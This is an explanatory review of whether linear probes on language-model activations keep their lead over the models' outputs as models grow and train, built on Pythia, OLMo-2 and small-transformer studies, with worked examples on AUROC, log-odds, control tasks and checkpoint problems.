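# Do linear probes keep their lead over behavioural readouts as language models grow?

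## What a probe's lead is and how it is measured

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to learn what information they carry. In a language model, a probe can often recover a fact that the model's answers get wrong or do not yet show. The probe's lead is the gap between what it recovers and what the answers show. This lead is the main reason to consider probes for early warning, because a developer could use one to notice a new ability or a coming failure before it appears in the model's text.

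A probe's lead in a small model may not hold in a large one. The experiments that measured the lead at several sizes mostly used open models, whose weights anyone can download, with between 0.1 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These models are far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Many of the results come from 2026 preprints.

### From activations to a probe

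A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers in a model with 8B parameters, and passes it through a stack of layers. At each token's position, each layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the existing vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. Most probes read its values after a given layer, which are called activations. The three models in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) have 32 layers each, so a response of 1,000 tokens yields 32,000 activation vectors.

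After the last layer the model computes one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a further function turns the scores into probabilities. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, write the score of token i as λᵢ·h + βᵢ, where h is the final activation vector, λᵢ a list of weights and βᵢ a constant. In other words, the model's own output layer is a set of weighted sums. A linear probe has the same form:

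p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is an activation vector from some chosen layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so p is the probability that the label is "yes". The output layer's weights come from training the model to predict text in general, while an experimenter fits the probe's w and b to one label.

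To train a probe, the experimenter runs the model on labelled inputs, stores h for each, and adjusts w and b until p is close to the labels, leaving the model unchanged. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed the method as a general tool in work on image networks and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. In one such network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost continuously from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

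A probe's score on its own training examples is weak evidence, because thousands of weights can fit a few hundred labels by chance. Experimenters therefore test on held-out data. How much the test examples must differ from the training examples depends on the claim. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, asked 16 open models questions such as what the last letter of "cat" is, and made sure that no word appeared in both the training and the test set. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Their problems had 30 logical structures, and they trained each probe on 29 and tested it on the remaining one, which is harder than a random split.

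The layer should also be chosen on data other than the test set, because reporting the best test score across all layers inflates the probe's accuracy. Acharya and colleagues found that choosing the layer by test score would have raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. An inflation of 0.019 would matter little to a lead of 0.30 but would account for nearly all of a lead of 0.02. Larger models also tend to have more layers to choose from, which could inflate their scores more, although Acharya and colleagues saw no such pattern with depth.

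### What to compare the probe with

Probes are compared with behavioural readouts, which are measures taken from the model's output. The coarsest is free text, where the model writes an answer and the experimenter marks it. A digression or an answer in the wrong format then counts as an error, regardless of what the activations contained. Forced choice avoids this by comparing only the scores of the permitted answers, such as YES and NO, and taking the higher. The logit margin is the finest measure because it keeps the difference between the two scores. Margins of 0.1 and 6 both produce the answer YES, but a margin of 6 is much stronger evidence. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) uses a stricter margin, the correct answer's score minus the highest score of any other token.

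Villuri and colleagues prove that, within one prompt, each step from the final activations to the margin and then to the answer can lose information but not add it. A probe's lead will therefore tend to look larger when it is measured against a coarser readout.

Coarse readouts handicap small models most, which affects comparisons between sizes. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that producing the correct answer requires a more precise probability distribution than choosing it from a list, so a production test can hide what a weak model can distinguish. Consistent with this, *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) found that prompted answers were poor in small models and improved with size, and that forced choice did better than yes/no questions. In the larger Gemma 4 models, forced choice also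 did much better than comparing the probabilities of whole sentences. The two methods use different prompts, so this does not contradict the proof. A probe's lead over free text may therefore shrink with size simply because larger models are better at following the format.

Probes and margins produce graded scores, and the usual measure of how well these scores separate positive from negative cases is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose three positive cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negative cases score 0.5 and 0.2. The positive case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

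AUROC depends only on the order in which scores rank the items. If a model's margin in favour of YES rose by the same amount on every item, the AUROC would stay the same, even if every written answer became YES and accuracy fell to chance. A probe's lead therefore should not be calculated by subtracting the accuracy of written answers from the probe's AUROC. The probe of Villuri and colleagues on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, has an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 0.898 on the same problems. Comparing the model's answer accuracy with the probe's AUROC instead of the probe's accuracy would add almost 0.07 to the lead.

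### Three quantities that share a name

*Lead in training* is the number of training steps between the point where a probe first passes a fixed mark and the point where the model's output does. Experimenters can measure it on open models whose developers publish checkpoints, saved copies from different points in training, by fitting a new probe and scoring the output at each one. Xun did this with Pythia, a family of open models. In the 12B model, the probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at step 1,000, the earliest checkpoint in the study. The output's AUROC passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint, step 143,000. The checkpoint before that was step 64,000, so at a mark of 0.9 the lead is between 63,000 and 143,000 steps. The choice of mark affects the measured lead even more than the spacing of the checkpoints. The output had already reached 0.632 at step 4,000 (it dropped back to 0.561 at step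 8,000), so at a mark of 0.6 the same run gives a lead of at most 4,000 steps.

*Lead in tokens* is measured within a single response. A monitor applies the probe to each token as the model generates it and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. De Negri and colleagues study responses that fall into endless repetition. They subtract the position where the loop begins, its onset, from the position of the first alarm. An alarm at token 400 for a loop that starts at token 600 gives −200, a warning 200 tokens ahead. A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones, so they first fix the share of healthy responses that may set off an alarm, at 5% in their main results. *Circular Reasoning* (2026), which tracks hidden states to predict loops in reasoning models, reports an average warning of about 1,500 tokens.

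AUROC cannot replace this measurement when each response gets only one score. When De Negri and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring token of each response, which usually lies deep inside the loop, almost every early warning disappeared but the AUROC did not change.

*The probe–output gap* is the probe's score minus the behavioural score on the same task, for one model at one point in training. Most comparisons between released models report this gap because few developers publish intermediate checkpoints.

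A finding about one of these leads does not settle the others. If a model's output catches up with the probe by the end of training, no gap remains, however many steps that took. If the output never catches up, the gap persists and the lead in training has only a lower bound. The trends with model size could even run in opposite directions. A larger model might need more steps to catch up and still finish training with a smaller gap.

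Lead in tokens differs most from the other measures because it compares the time of an alarm with the time of a later event, while the other two compare two readings of the same fact. A probe may be much better than the written answer at telling true statements from false ones and still give no warning of a loop that starts 200 tokens later.

### The ceiling effect

Scores such as accuracy and AUROC cannot exceed 1. When a probe is close to that limit in every model, only the output has much room to improve, and its improvement narrows the gap whether or not the model has changed how it expresses what it encodes. The usual check is to repeat the comparison in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper limit. Here is the calculation for two invented models.

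| | Probe | Output | Raw gap | Probe, log-odds | Output, log-odds | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.20 | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| Large model | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 4.60 | 2.75 | 1.84 |

The raw gap shrinks to a sixth of its size, while the difference in log-odds stays near 1.8. In the small model, the probe is right 9 times for every error and the model's output 1.5 times, so the probe's odds of being right are 6 times the output's. In the large model, the figures are 99 and 15.7, a factor of 6.3. If the large model's output had reached an accuracy of 0.98, the difference in log-odds would have dropped to 0.70, and the lead would have narrowed on both scales.

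The right scale depends on the question. The raw gap shows how many extra cases in a hundred the probe gets right, and that number has fallen from 30 to 5. The log-odds are better suited to judging whether expression has gained on encoding.

Log-odds have their own weakness near a perfect score, where a few items decide the result. With 200 test items, a probe score of 0.99 means two errors. One error fewer would raise the difference in the second row from 1.84 to 2.54, and two more would lower it to 1.14. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so analysts must correct it before using it. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares models with people's guesses at the next word. It uses log-odds because they are unbounded, and adds a constant of one millionth to each probability.

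Acharya and colleagues found no robust trend with model size in the gap between probes and behavioural readouts for spelling once they accounted for probe saturation.

### When a probe succeeds without the model

Crediting a probe with a lead also assumes that its success reflects something in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task, as long as the activations preserve the input. Its success then comes from its own training rather than from the model. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the simple example of a probe that is meant to detect grammatical roles but can score well by memorising that "walk" goes with the label "verb".

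To measure this, Hewitt and Liang built control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 parts of speech and trained a second probe on those labels. The labels have no connection with grammar, so a probe can only learn them by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. On ELMo, a language model of the time, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the linear one was much more selective, which is a large part of the case for keeping probes linear. Still, 71.2% on random labels is a lot of memorisation for a linear probe. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity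 for parts of speech, so it is worth reporting when a probe was trained on a large labelled set.

In the same experiments, probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Some activations make words easier for a probe to memorise, and this can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Larger models usually have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more weights and more room to memorise, so a fair comparison between sizes needs a control at each size.

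In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) objects that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences. Later work has adapted control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one to test whether its probes only detect where in a chain of reasoning a hidden state came from. The control shuffles the labels among states from the same position, and the real probes beat it by an average AUROC of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

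Sometimes the label can be predicted from the prompt's text alone, without the model's activations. A text-only baseline tests for this. For the logic problems, Villuri and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.759 from the word overlap between premises and conclusion and 0.642 from a separate text encoder, against 0.964 for the probe. Acharya and colleagues subtract the baseline, reporting accuracy above that of the best predictor that uses only surface features, such as the word's length and its set of letters. They did not run a random-label control and instead rely on using different words for training and test.

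Untrained models provide another baseline. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained image network for handwritten digits, and its random layers alone cut the error from 8% to 2%. Several studies in Belinkov's review also found that random features of language models contain a good deal of decodable information. A probe on a trained model has to beat the untrained baseline before its score counts as evidence that the model has learned something.

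Even a probe that passes all of these tests shows only that the information is present in a form a linear classifier can use. Belinkov stresses that experimenters train the probe separately from the model, and that nothing in the procedure links the model's predictions to what the probe found. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. Xun added the probe's direction to the activations of six Pythia models at eight checkpoints each, and in 43 of the 48 combinations the effect on the answer was indistinguishable from that of a random direction. This matters less for an alarm than for a method of control, because a signal can reliably predict what is coming without causing it. The text-only baseline matters more for an alarm, because if the prompt alone gives the same warning, reading activations adds work without improving it.

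### Two expectations about size

One expectation is that the probe's lead shrinks as models grow. On this view, small models encode many things that they cannot yet put into an answer, because they have had little practice with the format or because the output layer weights the evidence poorly, and larger models overcome these problems. The difference in log-odds should then fall with size, even when the behavioural readout is the logit margin, and the output should reach its threshold in training soon after the probe does. Prompted answers do improve with size, which supports this view, but that evidence comes from coarse readouts, where the lead narrows most easily.

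Alternatively, a larger model may both encode more and express more of what it encodes in its answers, so that the probe's lead stays about the same. The raw gap may well shrink as both scores approach 1, as in the invented example, but the difference in log-odds should stay roughly level, and the output should still reach its threshold score at a much larger model size than the probe does.

Both assume that the small model starts with a lead. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found Pythia models of 160M and 410M parameters in which the probe's accuracy stayed flat through training and ended at or below its baseline. The lead may also depend on task difficulty. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), a geometric measure of the activations changed before behaviour did when the task was hard for the model, and at the same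 time when it was easy. A fixed task gets easier as models grow, so a lead that vanishes on it could return on a harder one.

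## Pythia and OLMo-2 training runs: when the probe and the output each succeed

Most of the evidence on how far probes lead outputs during training comes from Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI built for comparing checkpoints and sizes. The models range from 70M to 12B parameters. EleutherAI trained them on the same public text in the same order and released 154 checkpoints for each, from step 0 to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2 million tokens, so the first 1,000 steps use about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. Studies that use a second family usually choose OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI, which has a different architecture, tokenizer and training recipe.

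### A probe that succeeds at once

Xun's "Lagged Coupling" covers the widest range of model sizes. It tests six Pythia models (160M, 410M, 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B) at eight checkpoints on four families of tasks, for 192 combinations. The first seven checkpoints run from step 1,000 to step 64,000, doubling each time, and the last is step 143,000. Every task is a controlled contrast between answer formats. The first family contains only that contrast, the second adds distracting surface cues, the third sets the correct answer against one that training made more likely, and the fourth adds related but wrong material.

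Each combination has three measurements. The first is the AUROC of a probe on one layer, which Xun chose by a rule fixed in advance. The second is the AUROC of the answer score, Xun's strict version of the logit margin. The third is the change in the answer score after a push of length 1 along the probe's direction, compared with the change after pushes of the same length in random directions.

On the development data, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.990 at every size and checkpoint, including step 1,000. The paper gives a minimum of 0.982 for the test data, but this cannot hold for all 192 combinations, because the paper also reports three, all at 12B, in which the development and test scores differed by more than 0.1. If both scores were at least 0.982, they could differ by at most 0.018. In those three combinations, the test AUROC must have been between 0.87 and 0.90, which is still good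 but makes the probe slightly less uniform across sizes than the reported minimum suggests.

The output took far longer than the probe to succeed. Xun gives the full series of output AUROCs for the four largest models. This table shows five checkpoints from that series and the first checkpoint at which each model reached each of three AUROC levels.

| Model | Step 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 143,000 | Reaches 0.7 | Reaches 0.8 | Reaches 0.9 |
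|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.647 | 0.478 | 0.583 | 0.665 | 0.711 | 143,000 | never | never |
| 2.8B | 0.534 | 0.519 | 0.687 | 0.857 | 0.968 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 143,000 |
| 6.9B | 0.569 | 0.493 | 0.775 | 0.877 | 0.896 | 16,000 | 32,000 | never |
| 12B | 0.524 | 0.632 | 0.662 | 0.815 | 0.909 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 143,000 |

Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had a detectable effect in only five of the 48 pairings of model and checkpoint. Four lowered the answer score, all within the first 2,000 steps, and one raised it, in the 12B model at step 8,000. At the threshold Xun used, about two of the 48 would show an effect by chance. The test had little chance of detecting an effect in the 6.9B and 12B models, because a typical random push moved the answer score by about 0.03, roughly twice the largest effect of the probe's direction anywhere in the study (0.016).

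### Does the lag stay the same as models grow?

Xun concludes that the lag does not shrink with scale, mainly from a regression of the size of the output's catch-up on the logarithm of the parameter count. The slope's 95% interval runs from −0.722 to +0.438. With only six model sizes, the interval is wide enough to be consistent with a lag that shrinks, grows or stays constant with model size, so the regression does not establish that there is no trend.

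The output scores show no consistent trend with scale either. The paper describes the output's development as "progressively later at larger scales", yet the smallest model in the table is the slowest at every mark. The 2.8B and 12B models reach all three marks at the same checkpoints, and the 6.9B model is the fastest to 0.7 and 0.8 but never reaches 0.9. A figure caption that covers only the 6.9B and 12B models states that the gap widens with scale. The 12B output scores 0.06 to 0.12 below the 6.9B output between steps 16,000 and 64,000, but is 0.013 ahead by the end of training.

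The trend in the probe–output gap at the end of training depends just as much on which model sizes one compares. The probe scores at or near 1 throughout, so the gap is about 1 minus the output's score. It is 0.29 at 1B, 0.03 at 2.8B, 0.10 at 6.9B and 0.09 at 12B. The gap therefore falls by two thirds between 1B and 12B, but nearly triples between 2.8B and 12B. The log-odds comparison is not useful here because the probe's score is too close to 1.

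Xun pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules before collecting the data. The hypotheses were that control over the model's answers begins at one identifiable point that shifts with model size, or that it consolidates steadily over training. Both verdicts were indeterminate. The slope of the onset step against size was +0.24, with an interval from −0.60 to +0.87. Over training time, three sizes showed a steady trend and three did not, and one of the three that did (2.8B) passed the threshold by less than a hundred-billionth. In 66 of 191 combinations, development ran backwards on the study's index. The OLMo-2 replication found the same ordering with smaller effects, but it used only two sizes, and the rules capped any result from fewer than three at "weak".

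Xun also reports that the probe led in 11 out of 11 "pattern-1" combinations and that the reverse order never occurred. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper defines pattern-1 combinations as those whose milestones arrive in the expected order. The 11 cases are also a small part of the 192.

### Could the probe be reading the prompt?

The probe is nearly perfect after less than 1% of the model's training, at 160M parameters as well as at 12B. It may therefore be recovering the answer from the wording of the prompt, which would not require a trained model. Xun reports neither a text-only baseline nor a probe on an untrained model, and the first checkpoint is at step 1,000, so the results do not rule this out. The paper also includes no example prompts, so readers cannot judge how much the wording reveals.

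*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the worry is realistic. It reports results from probes fitted to Pythia-6.9B at step 0, when the model's weights were still random. In one task, the model reads a text such as "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", where the correct next word is "Jane". A probe predicted whether the answer was the first or second name with 0.92 accuracy. On three tasks about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, or whether a comparison is true, accuracy was between 0.86 and 0.89. The training and test sets shared individual numbers, so the probe could learn a value for each number from its token alone. On simple subject–verb agreement, accuracy was only 0.60.

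Xun has one piece of evidence that training changed the activations. Between steps 1,000 and 143,000, the component of the activations along the probe's direction grew by a factor of 2.0 in the 160M model and 56.8 in the 12B model. But this is an absolute size, which would also grow if training made the activations larger in every direction. Comparing it with the total length of the activations would show whether the growth was specific to the probe's direction.

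If a text classifier could predict the label as well as the probe does, the measured lag is the time the model takes to act on information that was evident from the prompt. The output curves would still show when each model learns the task, but not that anything inside the model was ahead of its answers. In any case, a probe that is already at its maximum at the first checkpoint could not signal a later change.

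### Binding, where the probe has to wait for the model

A stronger test uses a label that a probe cannot get from the words alone. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* tests binding, which means tracking which items go together. A prompt might pair "lock" with "balance" and "mutex" with "queue", list several more pairs, add some distracting tokens and end with a question about which task belongs to "lock". The experimenters draw new pairs for every trial, so no entity has a usual partner. With six pairs, a classifier given only the set of words in the prompt would be right one time in six (0.167). The probe reads the activations at the last token of the question, so it can beat that baseline only if the model has carried information about the right partner to that position.

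The probe's accuracy stayed near chance throughout training at 160M and 410M. At 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B it rose as training went on and ended between 0.65 and 0.71, with little difference between the sizes. This looks like a threshold somewhere between 410M and 1B, followed by a plateau, although three models are limited evidence for a plateau. The near-chance scores at the small sizes also confirm that the probe does not automatically succeed on this label.

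The model's errors are more revealing. For the 1.4B model, the experimenters took the wrong answers from 400 trials at each of four checkpoints. They recorded whether the probe had the right answer and whether the model had given the correct candidate a probability of at least one sixth, the share it would get if all six candidates were equally likely.

| Step | Wrong answers | Probe right, low probability | Probe right, higher probability | Probe wrong |
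|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 64 | 11 | 255 |
| 8,000 | 321 | 64 | 10 | 247 |
| 32,000 | 306 | 134 | 22 | 150 |
| 143,000 | 272 | 147 | 78 | 47 |

The probe was right on 23% of the model's errors at step 1,000, barely better than guessing, and on 83% at the end of training. Most of the growth came after step 8,000. The probe's lead here appears late and keeps growing, whereas in Xun's tasks it is largest at the start and then narrows. The two patterns need not conflict. In Xun's tasks the probe's accuracy was already at its ceiling, so only the output could improve, while the 1.4B model learned to encode bindings much faster than it learned to use them in its answers.

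In 147 of the final errors, the model gave the correct candidate less than an even share of the probability, so looking at that candidate's probability would not have revealed what the probe found. The full pattern of scores may still contain that information. To test this, the experimenters trained one decoder on the activations just before the output layer and another on the 25 candidates' logits. The two did about equally well on the late checkpoint's errors (difference in log loss −0.007, interval −0.179 to 0.162). This is a weak test, because both decoders had only 20 training examples per candidate and were tested on a new prompt template. Their accuracies on those errors were 0.140 and 0.181, about what guessing among the six candidates would give.

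Much of the probe's advantage seems to depend on which layer is probed. At the end of training, probe accuracy for the 1.4B model was about 0.70 at the best layer and 0.38 at the last, while the model answered correctly in 32% of trials. The probe's lead over the output was therefore about 0.38 at the best layer and 0.06 at the last, though these gaps are approximate because the figures come from separate sets of trials. According to the paper, lower accuracy at the last layer does not prove that the information has disappeared there, since it may only be harder for a linear probe to separate.

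The binding task results differ from Xun's on the probe's lead in training. The experimenters tested the 1.4B model at every public checkpoint, using a second implementation that shares no analysis code with the first. The probe's score rose from 0.261 to 0.972, and the output's reached 0.610. These scores are higher than in the first implementation because the trials differ. The gap grew by 0.179 for every tenfold increase in training steps (interval 0.126 to 0.279). But the output started to improve only 0.061 decades after the probe, a factor of 1.15 in training steps, and the interval of −0.100 to 0.212 includes zero. The probe was already above its baseline at the first checkpoint, so its true start could be earlier. These data suggest that the probe and the output begin to improve at about the same time, and that the probe then improves much faster.

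The study has limited evidence on how output accuracy changes with model size. On the trials it used for its interventions, the 1.4B and 6.9B models answered 32.3% and 32.1% correctly at the end of training. Their probe scores were also similar, which suggests that the gap between probe and output did not change over a fivefold increase in size. However, the 6.9B model appears to have reached 41.7% on another set of trials.

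The interventions in this study qualify Xun's null results by showing that a direction related to a probe can change a Pythia model's answers when the intervention is large and the task is suitable. The experimenters pushed the activations from the answer the model was giving towards the one the probe had decoded, and scaled the push to half the activation's length. In the final 1.4B checkpoint, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a random direction. At step 8,000, pushing towards the true answer corrected 239 of 298 errors, while pushing towards the probe's answer corrected only 56. The model's later layers could evidently already turn the right signal into the right answer, but the activations often lacked a signal that the probe could read.

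The OLMo-2 results are harder to use. The probe ended at 2.33 times the baseline in the 1B model, 1.20 times in the 7B model and 1.58 times in the 13B model, so the largest model did not encode the bindings best. The 7B series stops early, and the authors did not release the code that produced these numbers, so nobody can check how they chose the layers.

Comparing OLMo-2-7B before and after fine-tuning is more informative, because it shows the ceiling effect in real data. When the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned the model on example conversations, its failures on the binding task fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 trials, and the probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953. If the probe was scored on the same mix of trials, its lead over the output shrank from 0.27 to 0.10 in raw accuracy but barely changed in log-odds, from 1.25 to 1.24.

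### How a model learns to read out what it encodes

The output layer may be one reason a model encodes an answer but fails to give it. This layer's weights form the unembedding matrix, or readout, which has one row for each token. The model has to learn these rows from scratch. If the activations separate two answers along a direction in which the rows for those answers do not yet differ, a probe can detect the distinction even though the logits do not reflect it.

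The effect of a training step on a logit has three parts. Writing h for the final activation vector and w for the token's row, He and colleagues split the change as follows:

Δ(h·w) = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

The first term comes from a change in what the model encodes, the second from a change in the readout, and the third from both changing together. An output curve shows only their sum. To isolate the effect of the readout, He and colleagues multiplied the activations of one checkpoint by the readout of another. After "The keys to the cabinet", the activations of Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gave "is" a higher score than "are" with the readout from the same step, but gave "are" the higher score with the readout from the end of training.

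He and colleagues also tracked the readout itself. In Pythia models of 160M, 1B and 6.9B, the readout's rows reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, which is 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. Around the same time, the rows began to reflect the meanings of words. They took 35 broad categories from the dictionary database WordNet, such as nouns for animals, and tested whether a classifier could tell from a token's row which category it belonged to. In the 160M model, median accuracy rose from chance (0.499) to 0.874, and all 35 categories were recognisable by step 1,000. OLMo-2-7B showed a similar peak in reorganisation 1% to 3% of the way through its main training phase, but the peak did not stand out clearly from chance fluctuations.

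The probe's lead was large just as this reorganisation began. On simple subject–verb agreement at step 512, the probe's accuracy was 0.97 in the 1B model and 0.93 in the 6.9B model, while both models' outputs were at 0.50. By step 2,000 all four scores were 1.00. The untrained baselines were low (0.45 and 0.60), so the probe's accuracy reflected something the models had learned. Output accuracy had already risen by the next checkpoint, step 1,000, so the lead may have lasted no more than a few hundred steps. The checkpoints are too far apart to show whether it lasted longer in one model than in the other.

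The team trained three 31M-parameter models with different learning rates for the readout, the setting that determines how far each step moves its weights. One used the standard rate, one a quarter of it and one four times it. At steps 256 and 512, the gap between a probe and the output was larger the slower the readout learned. The gap closed by step 1,024 in the standard and fast models and by step 2,048 in the slow one, yet the models' final losses were within 0.06 of each other. These runs measured only how common the next token is, a much simpler property than an answer to a question, but they show that a training setting can change the probe's lead without much effect on the finished model. In comparisons across sizes or families, differences in the training recipe can therefore look like effects of size.

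The readout's delay is a limited explanation. When the team applied the step-1,000 readout to activations from step 256 of the 1B model, the prediction loss fell by 1.50 across text in nine languages, but only 2.3% of that text was English. For English, the best readout from any other checkpoint lowered the loss by just 0.05. The "keys" example also depends on how the activation space happens to be oriented. The final readout raised accuracy on such sentences from 0.800 to 0.925, but after the team rotated it to line up with the earlier readout, accuracy fell to 0.566. More importantly, a slow start in the readout cannot account for the length of the lag, because most of the reorganisation was over by step 2,000, while Xun's outputs went on improving for another 140,000 steps.

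Some gaps between the probe and the output never closed. The next table gives the final results for eight tasks, with the probe applied to the final activations. In the finished 6.9B model, the probe scored at least 0.99 on all eight.

| Task | Probe on untrained 6.9B | Output, finished 6.9B | Final gap at 1B | Final gap at 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, simple | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
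| Agreement across a phrase | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Agreement, subject relative clause | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Agreement, object relative clause | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Who received the object | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Which number is greater | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Which number is smaller | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Is the comparison true | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

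A subject relative clause is one like "The author that admires the senators", which should continue with "likes" rather than "like". In an object relative clause, the phrase would be "The author that the senators admire". The average gap over all eight tasks is between 0.22 and 0.23 at both sizes. The number tasks deserve little weight because the untrained baseline is high and the training and test items were less strictly separated for the 1B model's probes. Without those tasks, the average gap is about 0.075 at both sizes. Whether a gap remained depended on the task, and the sevenfold difference in size had no visible effect.

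For relative clauses, the readout could still explain the gap between probe and output at the end of training, because the probe reads the same activations that the readout multiplies. On subject relative clauses, even the best readout from another intermediate checkpoint left 85% of the gap in place, so the readout's timing does not explain most of it. The result also depends on how the output is measured. The 6.9B model gave the right verb form a higher score than the wrong one in 75% of these sentences, but the right form was never its most likely next word, so a test of written answers would have scored the output at zero.

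### One training run per size

Xun, the binding study, and He and colleagues all used a single training run for each Pythia size. Every run starts from random weights set by a seed, and a different seed can change when a model learns something. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* by following ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes from 14M to 410M. They gave the models single prompts, such as a sequence of numbers followed by the same sequence without its last item, and looked for the first checkpoint at which the missing item was the most likely next token.

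The step at which this happened varied between seeds at the same model size, and in some of the smallest models it never happened. Larger models succeeded earlier on average, and all ten runs at each of the 160M and 410M sizes succeeded. However, when the team tried several versions of the copying task, only seven of the ten 410M runs could do them all.

The order of the models in a comparison between sizes may therefore be due to chance. Even if size had no effect, two single runs would differ, and the larger model would come first half the time. The drop in Xun's final output score from 0.968 at 2.8B to 0.896 at 6.9B could reflect size, seed or both. A confidence interval from resampling test items, like the one for the 1.4B model's onset lag, does not cover variation between seeds.

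The lead may vary less between seeds than either onset does, because the probe and the output belong to the same run and a late start could delay both. The experiments of Baherwani and colleagues offer a reason to expect this for some tasks. They found that each new ability appeared together with new patterns of attention, the mechanism that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. When they copied those patterns into the preceding checkpoint, most of the ability appeared there too. Without the right pattern, the needed information has not yet reached the last token, so a probe at that position should fail along with the output. But they did not train probes, and none of these studies measured the lead over several seeds. The experiment also only covered models up to 410M parameters, which is below the size at which bindings became readable.

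The probability of the right answer on a single prompt jumped within one checkpoint interval, and different prompts jumped at different times. An average over many prompts can therefore climb slowly even if no individual ability improves gradually, so the gradual output curves in Xun's table may consist of many sudden changes. More frequent checkpoints would help show whether they do. The released Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart after the earliest phase, which is too coarse for at least one known event, a period when the 160M model does worse than chance at identifying who received an object. In *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, teys7007 repeated the run with a checkpoint every 50 steps and found the low point at step 2,850.

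Pythia's model sizes are also less comparable than they seem. According to *Pythia*, a guide to the suite's released files, the configurations of the 6.9B and 12B models left out an initialisation value, so they started from a different distribution of random weights than the smaller models. The guide also notes that in older versions of the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models, the checkpoint labelled step 1,000 is actually step 500 of a run with batches twice as large.

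The 2.8B model has a more serious problem. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* documents faulty copies of the standard version (the one not trained on deduplicated text). In one release, every checkpoint contains the same weights, which nearly match those of the finished deduplicated model. In a later release, some files have the same fault, and others are copies of the deduplicated model at the corresponding step. An experimenter who loaded the identical checkpoints would see both probe and output succeed at step 0 and conclude that the probe had no lead. The binding study left out the 2.8B model for this reason. Xun compared the weights of all checkpoints before using them, found the fault and switched to a sound version. The changing scores in the 2.8B row confirm that those checkpoints differ. However, Xun does not specify which version it was, and a deduplicated or older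 version would differ from the other five models in its data or training set-up. This matters because the 2.8B model has the highest final output score, and without it the gap at the end of training would shrink steadily from 1B to 12B.

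## Arithmetic and sorting in small transformers: how task difficulty sets the lead

The Pythia models learned from ordinary text, so nobody controlled how often a given task appeared in the training data or how hard it was. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa controls both by training six small models, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, from scratch on computer-generated problems. Each model trains on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting lists, comparing two numbers, finding the parity of a string of bits (whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s), addition, multiplication, and modular arithmetic (finding the remainder after a division).

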